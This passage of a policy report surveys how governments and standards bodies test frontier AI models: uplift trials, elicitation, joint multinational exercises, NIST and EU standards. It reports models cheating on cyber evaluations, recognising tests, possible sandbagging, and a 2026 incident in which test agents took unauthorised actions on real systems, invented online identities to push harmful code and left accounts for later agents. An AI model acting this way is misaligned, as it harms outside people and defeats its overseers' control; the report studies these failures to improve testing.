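The available figures for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, come from the developer. KrASIA reported Z.ai's claim of 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. If that were comparable with CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2, Z.ai would have more than doubled the score in two months. Given how Z.ai's earlier coding claim fared, it would be wise to wait for an independent test before relying on this one.

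### Uplift studies

Benchmarks and ranges measure what a model can do alone. A person still has to do the laboratory work to make a biological weapon, so agencies also need uplift studies.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) describes the best example so far, a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Over the summer of 2025, both groups attempted tasks in a real laboratory that together represented a virology workflow.

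About 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. From the pooled data, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

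The design is worth copying. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was more talented. The control group could use the internet, so the comparison doesn't credit the model with things anyone can look up. The researchers also chose their main outcome in advance, so they couldn't pick the most striking result afterwards.

The trial still does not establish how dangerous today's models are. Only about nine people completed the core tasks, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The models tested date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones appeared within a year. Uplift studies generally go out of date quickly because recruiting people and waiting for experiments takes months. Benchmarks are faster but less realistic, so agencies need both.

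AISI did not measure uplift on Zero Energy either. The model made its attempts without human help, and a skilled attacker working with the model might have done better than either could alone.

### Weak elicitation

A model may score low because testers did a poor job of drawing out its ability. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. AISI later found that raising such limits changes models' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, and how fast frontier models appear to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, but AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped.

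Small details can also affect scores. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai that told the model how to format its answer. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. A tester who didn't know about it would have mistaken a formatting problem for weaker mathematical ability.

CAISI tries to set up each model so it can perform well, then checks the setup. It ran GLM-5.2 with the settings recommended by its developer, Z.ai, and reproduced two of the company's published scores, which made a serious configuration error unlikely. For the American models, CAISI used versions without the external filters that block dangerous requests. But the models were still trained to refuse some requests, so CAISI may have underestimated some abilities.

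No amount of elicitation can prove that an ability is absent, since someone may later find a better method. Testers should therefore report how hard they tried along with the score, and leave a margin below any danger threshold.

### Cheating

In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating usually inflates a score, so it can make a model look more dangerous than it is and hide real differences between models.

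Cheating is unusually hard to define in hacking tests, because finding an unexpected way in is part of the skill. Copying a leaked answer shows very little ability, but finding a real weakness that the designers overlooked may show more than the test required. AISI had not planned any of the routes the models took on Zero Energy, so it had to examine how the models succeeded as well as whether they did.

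Testers mainly respond by reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did. A single attempt can use tens of millions of tokens, far too many for a person to read closely, so AISI has built software that helps testers find the important passages. Private tests such as PortBench also help, but outsiders can't check their questions for mistakes.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can also work out that they are in a test. In spring 2026, AISI placed an agent built with the open-source program OpenClaw in a sealed test environment. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

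The main worry in a capability test is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. Sandbagging could explain a model's failure on the Zero Energy range, but it can't produce a false success, so it casts no doubt on GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes there. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging in an exercise where one team tries to expose what another has hidden.

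Alignment tests are more vulnerable to a model recognizing that it is being tested, because this can skew the result in either direction. The model might behave well because it suspects someone is watching, or recklessly because it believes nothing around it is real. Testers can make their environments more realistic, but in 2026 they learned that realism also creates risks.

### When tests reached real systems

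In summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

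UK AISI's own incident with Mythos 5 had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had accepted this risk with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved.

The test compared two cyber ranges across 122 attempts by seven models. The 19 unauthorised actions came from ten of those attempts, nine of the 43 by Mythos 5 and one of the 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 invented several online identities to persuade a volunteer to accept its harmful code into the open-source project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but admitted that several cases narrowly avoided harm because a person was alert.

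On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the attempts within an hour. The behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI had no system for watching the test itself as it ran, so the team found the behaviour only through general network monitoring.

The test design partly encouraged the behaviour. In some attempts, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its permitted scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, either. These mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

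During the incident, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Those attempts were therefore not independent, although the usual calculation of sampling error assumes they are. This makes nine in 43 an unreliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this on a fresh attempt.

AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind. It also planned an outside review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its testers must now justify internet access for each test. AISI is adding live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and checks that the intended solution works. Zero Energy ran without internet access, which protected outsiders but denied the models a resource that any real attacker would have. This is another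 reason to think that AISI's result understates what the models can do.

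## Joint tests by several governments

Two agencies' tests of the same model are comparable if the results match, allowing for chance, or if the agencies can explain the difference. Even close partners find this hard to achieve. CAISI's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 did not match the score in its joint report with UK AISI.

Identical settings do not guarantee a fair comparison. In its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network (NAAIMES) recommends that agencies always grade answers with the same criteria and graders. How they get the answers depends on the purpose of the test. To measure the most each model can do, they may need different prompts for different models, because a prompt that suits one can make another perform worse.

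Agencies that share a method exchange code or advice but still run their own tests. For example, UK AISI and CAISI worked together on *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to analysing test transcripts. Agencies that share results can use each other's scores as evidence and check them. Under mutual recognition, an agency would accept a foreign agency's result in place of its own test. Developers would then need to submit each model only once, but a mistake by one agency would mislead all the others. In its guide, the Network does not ask members to recognise each other's results.

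### The International Network

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members in 2026 are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. At the launch, members issued a mission statement and a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*.

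The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK took over as coordinator. In DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government said the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

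The Network can organise tests and publish guidance, but it cannot make a company hand over a model or make a member follow its advice. Members also have their own reasons for taking part. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists promoting innovation and countering "authoritarian influence" among the American aims.

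### Three joint exercises

| | Pilot | Languages | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October–November 2024 | Presented February 2025 | Published July 2025 |
| Lead | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), UK (hacking) |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models in each part |
| Test material | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | 156 tasks in each of nine languages, plus 119 hacking tasks |
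| Who ran the tests | All three leaders | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore for fraud and leaks; UK, EU AI Office and Australia for hacking |

The three institutes in the pilot tested Meta's Llama on mathematics, answering questions from a given text, and general knowledge in 14 languages. They knew at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between strong models, but NIST explained that the purpose was to learn how to run a test together. The institutes found that small differences in method, and in how a team optimised the model, could affect the results, according to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*.

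The reports on the two later exercises do not list the United States among the participants, although the hacking tests used CAISI's version of one benchmark.

### What changed the results across languages

The second exercise tested safeguards with jailbreak attempts and with prompts about privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, people judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, especially against jailbreaks. For privacy, however, they were weaker in English than in several other languages.

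A third AI model also graded every response. Its grades differed from the human graders' on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The most common reason was that a response opened with a warning but then gave the harmful content.

An overall disagreement rate can make an automated grader look better than it is. Japan's team published a breakdown of 400 Japanese responses from each of two models. For one model, the grader accepted 40 responses that people had judged unacceptable, which is 10% of all the responses but about half of the 81 that people had judged unacceptable. For the other model, it accepted 19 of 30 such responses. An agency that relied on this grader would greatly underestimate how often the safeguards failed.

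The human labels had a weakness too, because the annotators could see the automated grader's verdicts. The organisers kept those verdicts off the main annotation sheet in the third exercise.

Translation sometimes changed the test. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a more neutral word for "copy". In another prompt, a translator changed the English word "Hello" to "Helo", and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because it did not recognise the word as English. Differences in law also affected the tests. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test respect for copyright, but the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

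Human graders also disagreed about what counts as harmful. The French and English graders saw similar answers to a question about disabling copyright protection, but only the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. But more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the models' responses.

Japan and Australia ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests independently, with the same settings as Singapore but slightly different computing environments. This could have been a direct test of comparability, but the main findings do not include a figure for how much the sites' results differed.

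### What changed the results for agents

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested models that use software tools. In the part on fraud and data leaks, one agent passed about 46% of its tasks on average and the other about 23%. These figures reflect incompetence as well as dangerous behavior, so comparing them with those from the second exercise can exaggerate the danger. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by using a tool incorrectly, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures.

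A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. The Canadian reviewers found that malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file worked less often in Farsi than in English. They suspected that the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. France's team concluded that testers should report separate pass rates for malicious requests, hidden instructions and harmless tasks.

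Automated graders did worse here than in the second exercise. One grader disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%.

For the hacking tests, the three agencies started from the same settings. Each model had ten attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The agencies then changed one setting at a time.

Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, had the clearest effect. As the agencies raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many distinct actions on one benchmark, but its average score fell by 39%. Model F was much less sensitive, probably because it had other settings that limited unlikely word choices. Two agencies could therefore record the same temperature and still run a model quite differently if their other settings differed. (The report's closing recommendations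 swap the two models' names.)

Changing the prompts had no statistically significant effect overall. Removing one of the agents' main tools lowered scores somewhat, but the agents usually worked around this. Doubling the token limit hardly helped, even though Model E reached the original limit in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark. A higher limit may help stronger models more, as Mythos Preview's results on AISI's range suggested.

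The scoring rule can matter more than any of these settings. On the easier benchmark, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others. An agency that counts a task as solved after one success in ten attempts would give full credit for all 45, while one that averages the attempts would give partial credit. The two could publish very different scores from the same runs.

Some of the tasks were also faulty. The instructions for one gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. The agents could often have worked around these faults, but both models may still have looked weaker than they were because of them.

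The exercise gave agencies a useful list of settings to record and check. It revealed less about whether agencies working independently would get the same score, because the main results pool the three agencies' runs.

### The 2026 consensus and its gaps

In February 2026, members published the practices they agreed on, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

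- decide what an evaluation is for before running it;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test;
- choose settings to suit the purpose, such as measuring a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use;
- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited;
- describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation;
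- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- report uncertainty and design tests with real-world use in mind;
- consider different languages and cultures.

These principles are sensible, but two agencies could follow all eight and still get different scores. The guide that followed in July is more precise. For example, it tells testers to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, because they may overestimate the model if they tune the prompts to the test questions. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

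Under the guide, testers should also record which company hosted the model, since hosts may run the same model with different memory limits or in a compressed form that performs worse. They should keep full logs and compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample. Following this advice would have exposed the grader's errors in Japanese.

The guide is for independent evaluators who use existing automated tests. It does not cover safeguard tests, uplift studies or alignment tests, and it leaves most of the special problems of testing agents to other publications. Formal consensus is therefore weakest on these tests, which are among the most important for national security. Members planned to work on agents next.

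The February statement left five questions open:

- whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm;
- what evaluators should prioritise when money and time are short;
- which information they should share;
- how flexible a standard report template should be;
- how to test a complete AI system instead of just the model inside it.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises some answers that individual members had proposed by July. France's institute advised evaluators to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with quick tests. Singapore's institute recommended testing complete systems in realistic environments and judging how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome.

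### Joint British and American evaluations

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and to share research and model access. They published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 that December. The next joint evaluation with the Americans listed by AISI, the British institute, is the July 2026 assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3. It was still the latest joint evaluation on NIST's list in December 2026.

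Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The agencies published their findings on 23 July, which gave defenders a few days' warning before anyone could download the model. Testing this early also limited the assessment. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the way Moonshot hosted the model restricted which tests the agencies could run. Their estimate of its overall cyber capability came from ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models.

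Agencies that publish a joint report settle their disagreements before publication. This is convenient for readers, but the Kimi K3 report gives only one set of scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether either agency would have reached the same scores alone. Publishing a few separate runs beside the joint result would help show how comparable the agencies' tests are.

### Obstacles to mutual recognition

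An agency can hardly accept a result without knowing how its partner obtained it, but sharing the details of a test for dangerous capabilities could help attackers or let the details leak into a model's training data. Canada's institute has proposed that evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive material, such as successful jailbreaks and questions about weapons. Foreign agencies could then judge the test's design but could not repeat the test exactly. Britain and America could probably solve this problem between themselves more easily than the whole Network could, because they have long exchanged classified intelligence.

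The members' legal roles also differ. UK AISI depends on companies' consent, while the EU's AI Office is a regulator with legal power to demand information and evaluate models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access for this reason. If AISI passed its findings to the AI Office, companies might become more guarded with AISI too. European officials would also need evidence that meets EU rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for evaluations to be reproducible, which is difficult when the questions are secret.

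Mutual recognition has some appeal for the US government, because it could spare American companies repeated tests abroad and CAISSI has a duty to oppose burdensome foreign regulation. It would be harder to persuade the government to accept foreign results in place of its own. Executive Order 14409 lets it examine covered frontier models before the "trusted partners" that receive early access. The threshold for covering a model is classified, so a foreign agency cannot check how the US applies it.

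It is also doubtful whether foreign governments count as trusted partners. The White House temporarily objected to sharing new models with AISI, which suggests that even a close ally is not assured of that status. Dropping the objection did not settle AISI's status under the order.

The US government can also cut off foreign access altogether. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's own employees. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers because it could not easily comply otherwise. As worded, the directive also covered AISI's British testers. They had access to Mythos 5 again by late July, but the episode showed that a joint testing programme can depend on an export decision that one partner makes alone.

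## Technical standards for testing

Standards bodies try to describe test methods more precisely than the International Network's principles do, so that people who didn't help write the methods can follow them.

### How a standard is made

Most international AI standards come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts from companies, universities, governments and other groups. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC work in much the same way, through their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). JTC 21 used this process to develop EN 18286, Europe's first standard for the EU's AI Act.

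| Step | What happens | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Someone makes the case for a standard, and the members decide whether to take it on | The European Commission requested AI standards in May 2023 |
| Drafting | A working group of experts writes and revises the text | JTC 21 had a mature draft by late 2025 |
| Comment | National bodies and other interested parties send in objections and corrections | Comments opened in late 2025 |
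| Vote | National bodies approve or reject the draft | Voting closed on 11 June 2026 |
| Publication | The standards body issues the text, usually for sale | CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 |

The CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management systems for the EU AI Act took more than three years from request to adoption. The request date comes from the Council of the EU's timeline, the voting date from the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the adoption date from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

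Committees work by consensus, which ISO defines as no important party keeping up its opposition on a substantial issue, so members can accept a standard they partly dislike. At ISO, a full draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

NIST staff draft guidance, collect public comments and publish a final version without a committee vote. This is usually faster than a process that requires a vote, but the guidance carries only NIST's authority.

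### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A voluntary standard can gain legal force through a law, a contract or a court's view of reasonable care. A law can require companies to follow the standard or, as in the EU, make it easier for companies that follow it to prove they comply with the law.

Buyers can make a standard a condition of sale, so that a supplier who ignores it breaks a contract. Governments are large buyers, which gives them influence over companies they do not regulate, since a developer that refuses a required test might lose the sale. NIST lists an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI at the purchasing stage for USAi, a federal AI service.

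In a negligence case, courts may also consult standards to decide whether a company took reasonable care. A company that skipped a test its competitors routinely run would have to explain why, but following common practice isn't a complete defence. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires. How courts will treat voluntary guidance on AI testing is still uncertain.

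### Management standards and test standards

A management standard covers how an organisation runs its processes. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. To earn a certificate, a company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the auditors who issue the certificates.

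NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has a similar purpose but offers no certificate. In December 2026, NIST released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for comment (NIST, 2026).

The ISO/IEC 42119 series is a set of standards for testing AI. Part 2, published in 2025, applies established software-testing methods to AI systems. Other parts deal with subjects such as red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The series provides test methods but does not set a pass mark for dangerous abilities.

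A company can satisfy a management standard and still release a dangerous model. Suppose a developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate identifies cyberattacks as a risk and puts a manager in charge of it. The manager requires the model to refuse at least 95% of 500 openly malicious hacking requests. The model refuses 98%, the manager approves the release, and the auditor finds every record in order. But nobody has tried hacking requests that look innocent. A test that omits them can miss a lot, as CAISI found when GLM-5.2 refused none of them.

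A good test standard would have required testing with the disguised requests too. It would not have covered what the company should do about the result, so developers need standards both for testing and for acting on results. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### NIST's guidance on misuse, benchmarks and uplift

NIST's oldest guidance for frontier testers, NIST AI 800-1, concerns misuse. The US AI Safety Institute published the first draft in July 2024, in a batch of documents that NIST released on a deadline set by President Biden's executive order (Miller, 2024, *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The second draft followed in January 2025 and is still the latest version on NIST's list.

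The draft advises developers to work out in advance how much risk they will accept and how people might misuse a model. Testers then estimate the marginal risk, meaning how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. A model that repeats a recipe from a public textbook adds little, even if the recipe is alarming. Testers also attack the safeguards as a real adversary would.

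In January 2026 CAISI released draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, for technical staff at developers, AI users and outside evaluators. CAISI had complained that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurements are valid. Under the draft, testers should define their objective before choosing a benchmark, then run the evaluation, and then analyse and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every objective and asks when other methods would work better.

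A companion report, NIST AI 800-3, argues for choosing an explicit statistical model when analysing results. The choice matters more than it may seem. Suppose a model attempts each of 100 questions ten times, always solves 50 of them and never solves the rest. Its accuracy on these questions is 50%, and repeating the test would give the same score. If the tester wants to know how the model would do on *all* questions of this type, the 100 questions are only a sample, and the standard error is

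√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05.

The 95% interval then runs from about 40% to 60%. Repeating the same questions a thousand times would not narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Testers therefore need to say which of the two accuracies they are reporting.

NIST has also drafted advice for evaluators who need to build their own tests because existing ones do not suit their application. Comments on that draft, which NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced, closed in October. ("TEVV" stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.)

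The newest draft, SP 2400-801, is about uplift studies. NIST opened it for comment on 24 November 2026 and is asking testers to criticise it (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Those who have run such studies should have plenty to contribute, since the studies are difficult to design. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers their methodological problems and possible solutions.

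Letting a study's comparison group search the internet makes the comparison fairer, but its members may come across AI-written answers, and the study may then understate what AI adds. Developers may also change a model halfway through the study.

Sample size is another problem. Suppose 5% of beginners can complete a dangerous task unaided, and testers want to detect whether a model doubles this to 10%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, each group needs roughly

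(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430 people.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants in total. Practical guidance would have to help testers who can't recruit 860 people, for example by suggesting outcomes that more beginners can achieve or by showing how to combine results from several tasks.

### Zero drafts and standards for agents

NIST is also trying to speed up the formal standards process. A "zero draft" is a text that NIST prepares with public input before handing it to a standards body, so that the committee does not start from a blank page. NIST released the first in July 2026, with comments open until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). (ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, represents the United States at ISO.)

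That draft contains templates for documenting datasets and models, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*. It applies more to what testers write down than to how they run a test, but consistent records would help outside testers know which model a developer supplied and what data went into it. NIST has separately outlined a zero draft on testing itself.

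Standards for agents are at an earlier stage. CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 with three aims: industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity (ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026)). NIST's Schlenoff noted in a presentation that no consensus standards for agents existed at that point.

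So far the initiative asks testers for evidence but does not give them a method to follow. The month before, in a Federal Register notice, CAISI (2026) had asked for concrete examples, case studies and recommendations on agent security, partly to develop ways to measure it.

### Incident practices for testers

NIST's most immediately useful guidance for people who test agents appeared in October 2026, a few months after several models had reached real systems during tests. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. The agencies advise testers to:

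- give an agent only the access that its task requires, with a list of permitted network destinations where possible;
- use fresh infrastructure for each run where possible, and limit communication between agents;
- tell the agent clearly what is in scope and what is off limits;
- build ways to stop an agent quickly, and try to defeat the controls before relying on them;
- expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes frequently.

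This advice covers all the main failures in UK AISI's July 2026 incident: open internet access, incomplete instructions, no live monitoring, and accounts that one agent left for others to use. Following it might not have prevented the incident, but it would have restricted the agents more and probably helped AISI notice the problem sooner.

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent leaks data because someone hid a command in a web page, the leak is not a control incident, although it may well be a cybersecurity incident. The distinction is useful because the two problems need different remedies. The agencies also define a near-miss as a case in which a control incident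 did not happen but was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

Organisations should score the severity of incidents, but the agencies leave severity scores for future work. Two laboratories could therefore rate the same event differently, which would make their reports hard to compare. Further guidance is likely. In November NIST published the findings of a workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists as future work updating the agency's main guide to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

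### The European standards and their delay

EN 18286 is a standard for the quality management systems that Article 17 of the AI Act requires from providers of "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It gives companies a clearer way to organise their compliance, but they need other standards for technical requirements such as cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore considerably overstates the standard's effect when it says that it "changes everything".

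Those standards are late. The Commission originally set a deadline of April 2025 for the whole set and later extended it to August 2026. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC still listed risk management, cybersecurity and logging (the automatic recording of what a system does) among the areas the wider set of standards would cover, and the logging part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) was still a draft.

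In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on a delayed standard if the earlier consultation went well. Comments from the consultation would then be held for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Both bodies called the measure exceptional and temporary. Its drawback is that companies may organise their compliance around a text whose faults the committee already knows about.

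A published European standard gains legal effect when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law, and that a cited standard gives a "presumption of conformity". The citation of EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026.

A presumption of conformity means that authorities must start by assuming that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. If a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows EN 18286, a regulator must presume that its quality management system complies with Article 17. The regulator can still rebut the presumption with evidence, and the company may use another method if it can show that the method satisfies the law. The presumption does not cover whether the software ranks applicants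 accurately, because EN 18286 does not address that.

The delay in standards helped to change the law. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but most of the standards describing how to meet them were missing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, cites the delayed standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. It also cites delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment.

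The amendment postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. This gives companies more time to prepare, but people assessed by these systems will wait up to 16 months longer for the law's protection. It did not postpone the separate duties on general-purpose models, for which the EU's Code of Practice is currently the main guide.

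### Do standards take longer to write than models last?

The evidence for this objection is good. EN 18286 was adopted 38 months after the Commission's request. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, it would have doubled about eight times in those 38 months, growing roughly 250-fold.

NIST's Jesse Dunietz said in GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to measure and evaluate early predictive systems, which only sort or score data. AI agents, which can act for themselves, are already in wide use.

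But the delay matters less for standards that set out testing methods than for those that name particular tests. A standard that named AISI's Zero Energy range would have been out of date before a committee could approve it, because models had already beaten the range in the first results AISI published. Rules that require testers to report the number of attempts, the token limit and the uncertainty would have been just as useful for GPT-6.2 Astra as for the models of 2024.

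Dunietz pointed out that most organisations still deploy older, predictive systems, so a late standard for them can do a lot of good. Standards bodies would therefore do best to standardise methods and reporting, and leave test tasks and danger thresholds to documents that an agency can revise within months. NIST's guidance could serve this purpose, although NIST has not finalised its misuse draft after almost two years.

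### Do large companies dominate the committees?

Committee work takes years and is often unpaid. A large developer can assign staff to it full time, while a small charity may struggle to send one person to occasional meetings. Companies also have an interest in standards that their existing processes already meet.

These concerns have reached the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. In January 2025, the complainant's representatives met the Commission to discuss the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21. The meeting shows that the concern is serious, but not that companies control the committee's decisions.

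In the United States, industry leadership in setting standards is official policy. A NIST report describes the American approach as "private sector-led", and the agent initiative promotes industry-led standards. People outside industry also face barriers besides money. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, told GovCIO Media that discussions often became so focused on technical processes that other professionals could not see how their work fitted in.

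Standards bodies reply that their process is open. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, helped with EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). All national members and stakeholders can comment during the consultation, and the Commission reviews the text before citing it. NIST also wants its zero drafts to broaden participation. Committees also need companies' knowledge of how their models behave and which tests are practical.

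These answers are reasonable, but a group can take part without having influence, and ANEC's presence does not show how often the committee adopted its proposals. The accelerated European procedure also weakens the argument from openness, because groups that cannot attend every meeting depend most on written comments, which the committee may now leave until the next version. Standards bodies could answer the objection more convincingly by publishing who proposed each important change and what the committee did with it.

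The objection also applies more to some provisions than to others. Companies have little to gain from distorting a formula for statistical uncertainty, which outsiders can check. A vague requirement to test "appropriately" would benefit them much more, because it lets each developer decide how thoroughly to look for dangers.

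## Voluntary review and licensing in the United States

The government cannot stop a release under a voluntary review, so the developer may turn the testers away, or ignore what they find, and release the model anyway. If a licence is required, the developer needs the government's permission before release, just as a drug company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a new medicine in the United States.

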